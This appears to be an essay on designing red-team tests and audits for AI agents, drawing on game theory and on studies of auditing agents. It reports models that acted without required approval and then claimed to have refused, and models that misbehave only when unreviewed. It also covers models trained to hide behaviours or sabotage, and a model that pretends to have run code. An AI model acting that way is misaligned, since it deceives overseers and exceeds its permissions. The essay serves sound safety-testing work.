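1. Write down what the attacker assumes about the target. This covers the opponent it trained against, how it predicts replies when it plans ahead, and which failures earn it reward. If the test finds nothing, these are the first places to look for an explanation. The attacker's instructions belong in the record too, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives.

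2. Train and test on the configuration that users will get, including its tools and sampling settings. Taking only a model's likeliest reply can miss failures that appear when it picks words at random. Testers should also check that the settings take effect. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, limited replies to 4,096 tokens, but the logs showed a limit of 16,384, which came from a setting that the software never read.

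3. Add targets of varied skill and noise, such as older versions, smaller models and copies with simulated errors. An attacker that meets only strong defenders gets little practice at punishing simple mistakes. AlphaExploitem gained from its pool of flawed opponents, and GPT-Red trained against many different defenders.

4. Start some tests in the middle of a task, from states that the target would rarely reach by itself. A tester can save an ordinary run, leave a file half-written or make a tool return an error, and let the target continue. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) does something similar by planting hazards in the starting state of agents' tasks. There is also indirect evidence from poker. When Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, wanted to model a program's play, they learned most by watching it face an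 opponent that called and raised at random. Watching it play itself or a near-equilibrium opponent took considerably more hands.

5. Block each failure and search again. In Go, Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only after they had blocked the passing trick. The simplest block is to stop rewarding the attacker for a known failure, which leaves the target unchanged. A tester who changes the target instead should retry each new attack on the original.

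6. Reserve runs for ordinary tasks with no attacker, and repeat the important tasks many times. An attacker pursues whatever earns it reward, and a target can also do damage that benefits nobody.

Repeated searches work better with several attackers. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found a test model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

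A group of attackers can still end up relying on one member. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) trained groups of candidate best responses and updated only the best performer at each step. In some games one candidate was always ahead, so the others never improved. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by training every candidate at each step, with more weight on the better ones.

### Why ordinary tasks need repeating

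Khurdi gave nine models 20 customer-service and IT tasks, and ran each task 8 to 32 times at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the agent had to wait for approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

In the development stage, 13 combinations of model and task led to damage at least once. A single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on average. For models held back for the final test, the average was 57.5%, but that rests on only five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set. Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out damage too rare to appear in the 8 to 32 runs.

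No task led to damage on every run, but 20 tasks are too few to show that systematic failures are rare in general. Models from one family also made the unapproved change while stating that they had refused. A tester who read only the transcripts would have recorded a safe refusal, but Khurdi found the change by comparing the database before and after each run.

A few repeats may be enough to compare two models' average failure rates, but finding the vulnerable cases takes many more. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports that the overall attack success rate stayed fairly stable across three runs of the same 60 cases. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) counts a case as failed if any of its repeated runs ends in an unsafe result, and the number of failed cases rose for every model as the runs increased. The two findings are compatible because an average can stay steady while different cases fail each time.

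### Practice with imperfect players

Robotics research provides some evidence that varied rationality helps in training, though the noisy player there is the attacker. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, trained simulated robots while an adversary applied forces to disrupt them. The adversary earned a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature α, which corresponds to 1/λ in the quantal response model. Training began with a high α, so that the adversary acted almost at random, and gradually lowered it towards zero. The adversary became more rational only if the robot's performance stayed above a set threshold.

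Compared with training without an adversary, this method improved average performance across 15 control tasks by 4.2% and robustness to changes such as different mass or friction by 48.7%. Training with a fully rational adversary throughout lowered performance by 5.7% and improved robustness by only 10.1%. Reddi and colleagues also froze each trained robot and trained a new adversary against it, so the final test did not depend on the adversary the robot had trained against.

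*UACER* (2025) builds on this method, and *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train a four-legged robot against an increasingly rational moving obstacle. A tester would need to reverse the roles and train an attacker against targets of varying rationality. It would be better to keep some noisy targets until the end of training, because the original schedule would have the attacker finish against the target that makes the fewest errors.

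Engineers who test self-driving software have varied how deeply simulated drivers reason. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) describes a traffic simulator whose drivers follow level-k models. Its developers tested two control policies in it and suggest using it to find difficult situations for future tests. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) applies similar models to junctions without traffic lights, with a mix of driving styles. The researchers compared an adaptive controller with a rule-based one, then used the results to tune the latter.

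The simulated drivers in these tests are trying to reach a destination, not to cause a crash, so they may create awkward situations that a hostile attacker would have no reason to set up. As with any level-k model, the range of situations depends on what the modeller assumes about level 0.

### Dividing effort between a flawed target and a perfect one

Suppose a tester has a model of a flawed target but isn't sure that the model is right. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a poker program whose designer has probably improved it a little since the planner last saw it. The planner might expect 75% of hands to go as before and want protection in the other 25%. Their method, restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the model σ<sub>fix</sub> with probability p and otherwise does as much harm as possible. The planner chooses the strategy α that maximises

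p × u(α, σ<sub>fix</sub>) + (1 − p) × (min over σ of u(α, σ))

where u is the planner's average payoff. At p = 0 this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 a best response to the model.

In the A/B/C game, take a flawed target that plays x with probability ε = 0.3. An attacker that always plays C earns 0.8 a round against this target and loses 1 against a perfect one, so it averages

0.8p − (1 − p) = 1.8p − 1

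The even mix of A and B earns 0 against either target. The attacker should therefore switch to C once p exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. Playing C only some of the time earns an amount in between, so the best plan goes straight from never playing C to always playing it. For other values of ε the threshold is 1/(6ε), so if the flawed target plays x only 20% of the time, the attacker needs to be more than 83% sure it is facing that target.

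Exploits without risk require no such confidence. In the noughts and crosses example, Milec and colleagues note that the corner opening becomes the better choice as soon as p is above 0, because it still draws against a perfect player. In poker, Johanson and colleagues found that hedging by setting p slightly below 1 made their strategies much harder to exploit and only slightly reduced their winnings against the modelled opponent.

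*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) extends the idea to games that aren't zero-sum. The opponent acts in its own interest with some probability and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most, even when this leaves it worse off. A rational opponent in a two-player zero-sum game already hurts the player as much as it can, so the concept adds nothing there.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both go straight, each loses 10. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. A driver can keep to that strategy while the chance of a purely hostile opponent is at most 10%, but above 10%, the safe strategy is to swerve every time.

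Safe opponent exploitation is a different approach, in which a player risks only as much as the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) call these losses gifts in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that an opponent gives a gift when the player has at least one equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. The player keeps a running total of gifts and switches to a risky exploit only when the total covers the most the exploit could lose.

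This could work against the poker maniac, who loses steadily to an equilibrium player, but it can't work in the A/B/C game. The attacker's only equilibrium strategy there is the even mix of A and B, and a target that plays x against that mix loses nothing. The attacker never receives a gift, so it never plays C, even against a target that plays x every time.

Jeary and Turrini adapt the method to players who know only an approximate equilibrium. Their version guarantees that the player does no worse than the worst case of its original strategy. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the traditional standard of safety is too strict, because strategies that don't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable anyway.

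### Why a tester can take more risks

All of these methods protect players who have to bear their losses, whereas a failed attack usually costs a tester only one run. If C lost c instead of 1, the attacker should switch to it once p exceeded

c / ((5 + c) × ε)

At ε = 0.3, the threshold falls from 56% when c is 1 to about 6.5% when c is 0.1 and under 1% when c is 0.01. A tester whose runs take few resources should try C even if the flawed target seems unlikely.

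A tester also doesn't have to settle on one strategy, because every failure found counts, whereas a player is judged on the average over all rounds. If the target plays x 10% of the time, C loses on average, but trying it 29 times gives a 95% chance of exposing the blunder. A tester should therefore reward attackers for each new failure, not only for their average payoff.

Testing this way can waste runs that could have gone to other attacks. An agent that can send real emails or delete real files also needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of its surroundings, before anyone tries risky attacks on it.

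### Measuring recall with planted failures

Nobody has a complete list of a deployed model's failures, so nobody can calculate an attacker's recall, the share of those failures it finds. Researchers can instead measure recall on models in which they have planted failures.

In the largest such test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and also trained the models not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per investigation. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool, which had a helper model write many varied passages for the target to continue.

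Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Recall on one kind of planted failure may therefore be a poor predictor of recall on another. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training.

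Different tools found different behaviours, which is another reason to use several attackers. When the agent could read results from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

Other audits have done better on smaller sets. Anthropic reports that an agent built to search broadly found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review many of its transcripts. Another agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had already named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failed runs involved subtle or rare behaviours.

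Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign models. But with only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, and these models had no training in concealment. Including benign models was useful because an auditor that flagged every model would also catch every saboteur. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls for reporting the false-flag rate alongside the detection rate for this reason.

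A planted failure can also be completely reliable and still escape standard attacks. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the reply. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Kane and colleagues tried ten attacks that either put words at the start of the model's answer or asked it to play another character. These attacks produced the bad behaviour no more often than they did in control models without the planted behaviour. The most likely explanation is that the attacks didn't recreate the situation that triggers it.

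Kane and colleagues could detect the hidden behaviour by training a small share of each model's parameters on examples of it, because models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. The same method worked on a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. Testers can use the method to confirm that a model has a behaviour without knowing what triggers it, but they must first suspect that behaviour.

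These audits mostly planted behaviours that appear fairly reliably in the right context, so they provide little evidence about recall for erratic failures.

### Crossing attackers with targets

Testers could measure that by planting failures with known rates. A small program could detect a trigger and then, with a set probability, pass the request to a version of the model that always fails. A probability of 1 would create a systematic failure, and probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would create increasingly erratic ones.

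The testers would then train three attackers from the same starting model, with the same computing budget:

- one against an optimised target, hardened until few attacks succeed, as the closest practical substitute for a rational one
- one against a quantal target, a copy with simulated errors that become rarer as they become more costly
- one against the actual target, with its planted failures.

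Finally, they would try every attacker on every target, including clean controls, and repeat the whole experiment with several training runs.

Johanson and colleagues did something similar in poker. For each of several programs, they calculated an approximate best response and played it against all the others. The table shows some of the results, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A player who folds every hand loses 750.)

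| Attacker | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against S1399 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −231 | −85 |
| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −701 | −305 |
| Best response to A80 | −312 | −557 | 1,048 | −231 |
| Best response to S1399 | −43 | −48 | −77 | 118 |
| Near-equilibrium player | 36 | 93 | 41 | 68 |

A60 is a very weak program, but the near-equilibrium player won only about 4% as much from it as the attacker built for it did. The attackers built for other programs all lost to A60. A tester who had tried any one of those attackers, or the near-equilibrium player, would not have learned how badly A60 could lose.

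For language models, the pattern of results could help separate the three causes of missed failures. If the attacker trained on the optimised target misses systematic failures that the attacker trained on the actual target finds, the likely cause is a wrong model of the target. If all three attackers miss the same systematic failures, but rewarding new kinds of attack uncovers them, the cause is too little exploration. If recall falls as the planted failures become rarer, but repeating each attack restores it, the cause is erratic behaviour.

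Planting more failures makes the estimate of an attacker's recall more precise. An attacker that finds 12 out of 20 has a measured recall of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. Finding 60 out of 100 narrows that interval to 50% to 70%. Testers also need to check that the planted failures occur and that their detectors recognise them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* tried its detectors on 21 runs with known outcomes and found no errors.

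Some combinations may produce no result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, several results are missing because GPT-5.6 refused to act as the auditor. Testers should leave missing results blank, because scoring them as zero would make the target look safe.

### Spending 10,000 runs

Suppose a tester can do 10,000 full runs of an agent, in addition to training the attackers and measuring their recall. One reasonable way to divide the runs is as follows.

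| Use | Runs | What a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different ordinary tasks, one run each | 2,000 | An average failure rate above 0.15% on tasks of this kind |
| 20 high-stakes tasks, 50 runs each | 1,000 | A failure rate above 5.8% on any one task |
| 300 unusual mid-task states, 5 runs each | 1,500 | An average failure rate above 0.2% across these states |
| Four rounds of attacks, with known failures blocked between rounds | 4,000 | Nothing about attacks that nobody tried |
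| 30 suspicious results, 50 runs each | 1,500 | These runs measure how often each failure recurs |

The tester runs most of the ordinary tasks only once because variety matters more than repetition for finding a first failure. If 2% of tasks make the agent fail every time, a sample of 100 tasks has a 13% chance of including none of them, however often the tester repeats each one. A sample of 2,000 would almost certainly include some. Repetition matters more for the high-stakes tasks, where even an occasional failure could be serious. At the rate Khurdi measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the unapproved change would fail to appear in 50 runs only about 0.02% of the time.

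The 5.8% limit applies to each high-stakes task separately. To be 95% confident about all 20 at once, the tester would have to accept a limit of about 11%.

The repeats at the end distinguish systematic failures from erratic ones. If an attack works in all 50 runs, its true success rate is very probably above 94%. If it works in three of the 50, the rate is probably between 1% and 17%, which may still be too high if the damage is severe.

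The tester should be ready to change this plan. If the fourth round of attacks still finds new failures, it would be sensible to move runs from other parts of the test or to report that the search stopped early. The budget is too small to find very rare failures reliably. If the agent fails in one ordinary run out of 10,000, the 2,000 ordinary runs have an 82% chance of missing it.

### What to report

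*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing, and keeping the different measures separate instead of combining them into one score. For a target that may be erratic, a report should include:

- the number of attempts per case, and whether one success among them counts as a failure of the target
- the target's version, tools, instructions and sampling settings
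- what each attacker trained against, how it predicted replies and what earned it reward
- every failure found, with its severity and how often it recurred when repeated
- an upper confidence limit on the rate of unseen failures, and the kind of tasks it applies to
- each attacker's recall for systematic and erratic planted failures, with its false-flag rate.

A result such as "the model resisted 99.9% of attacks" should be reported with the share of each kind of planted failure that the same attackers found. If they found 80% of planted systematic failures but only 10% of those that appear in one run out of 100, the high score is much better evidence about systematic failures than about rare ones.

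### Objections

Simulated noise may not resemble real errors. A language model that picks slightly worse words at random doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as one that misreads an instruction. Even small differences between targets can matter. Two of the poker programs that Johanson and colleagues tested differed only in how long their equilibrium calculations had run, yet the best response to one won about 30% less against the other than that program's own best response did. This is a good reason to train mainly on the actual target and to prefer real older versions over simulated errors. If the crossed experiment shows that practice against noisy copies doesn't improve recall, testers should stop using the copies.

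Trying more attacks also leaves fewer runs for each one. If a tester divides 4,000 runs among 40 attacks, each gets 100 runs and has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs one time in 100. With 400 attacks, each gets ten runs and has a 90% chance of missing it. Some attacks, such as the cyclic attack in Go, work only after a long search, so many short searches might never find them. Testers can try many attacks briefly and then concentrate on the promising ones, but this will favour failures that show early signs. The best balance probably differs between targets, and I know of no experiment that settles it for language models.

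Worst-case testing is still right when real attackers can adapt. A hostile user who can retry freely will look for the agent's weakest point, so good average behaviour offers little protection. A public agent that reads strangers' emails therefore needs to be tested with strong attackers trained directly against it, even if that leaves fewer runs for ordinary tasks. For an internal tool that handles only trusted material, accidents are more likely than attacks, so most test runs should cover ordinary use and unusual starting states.
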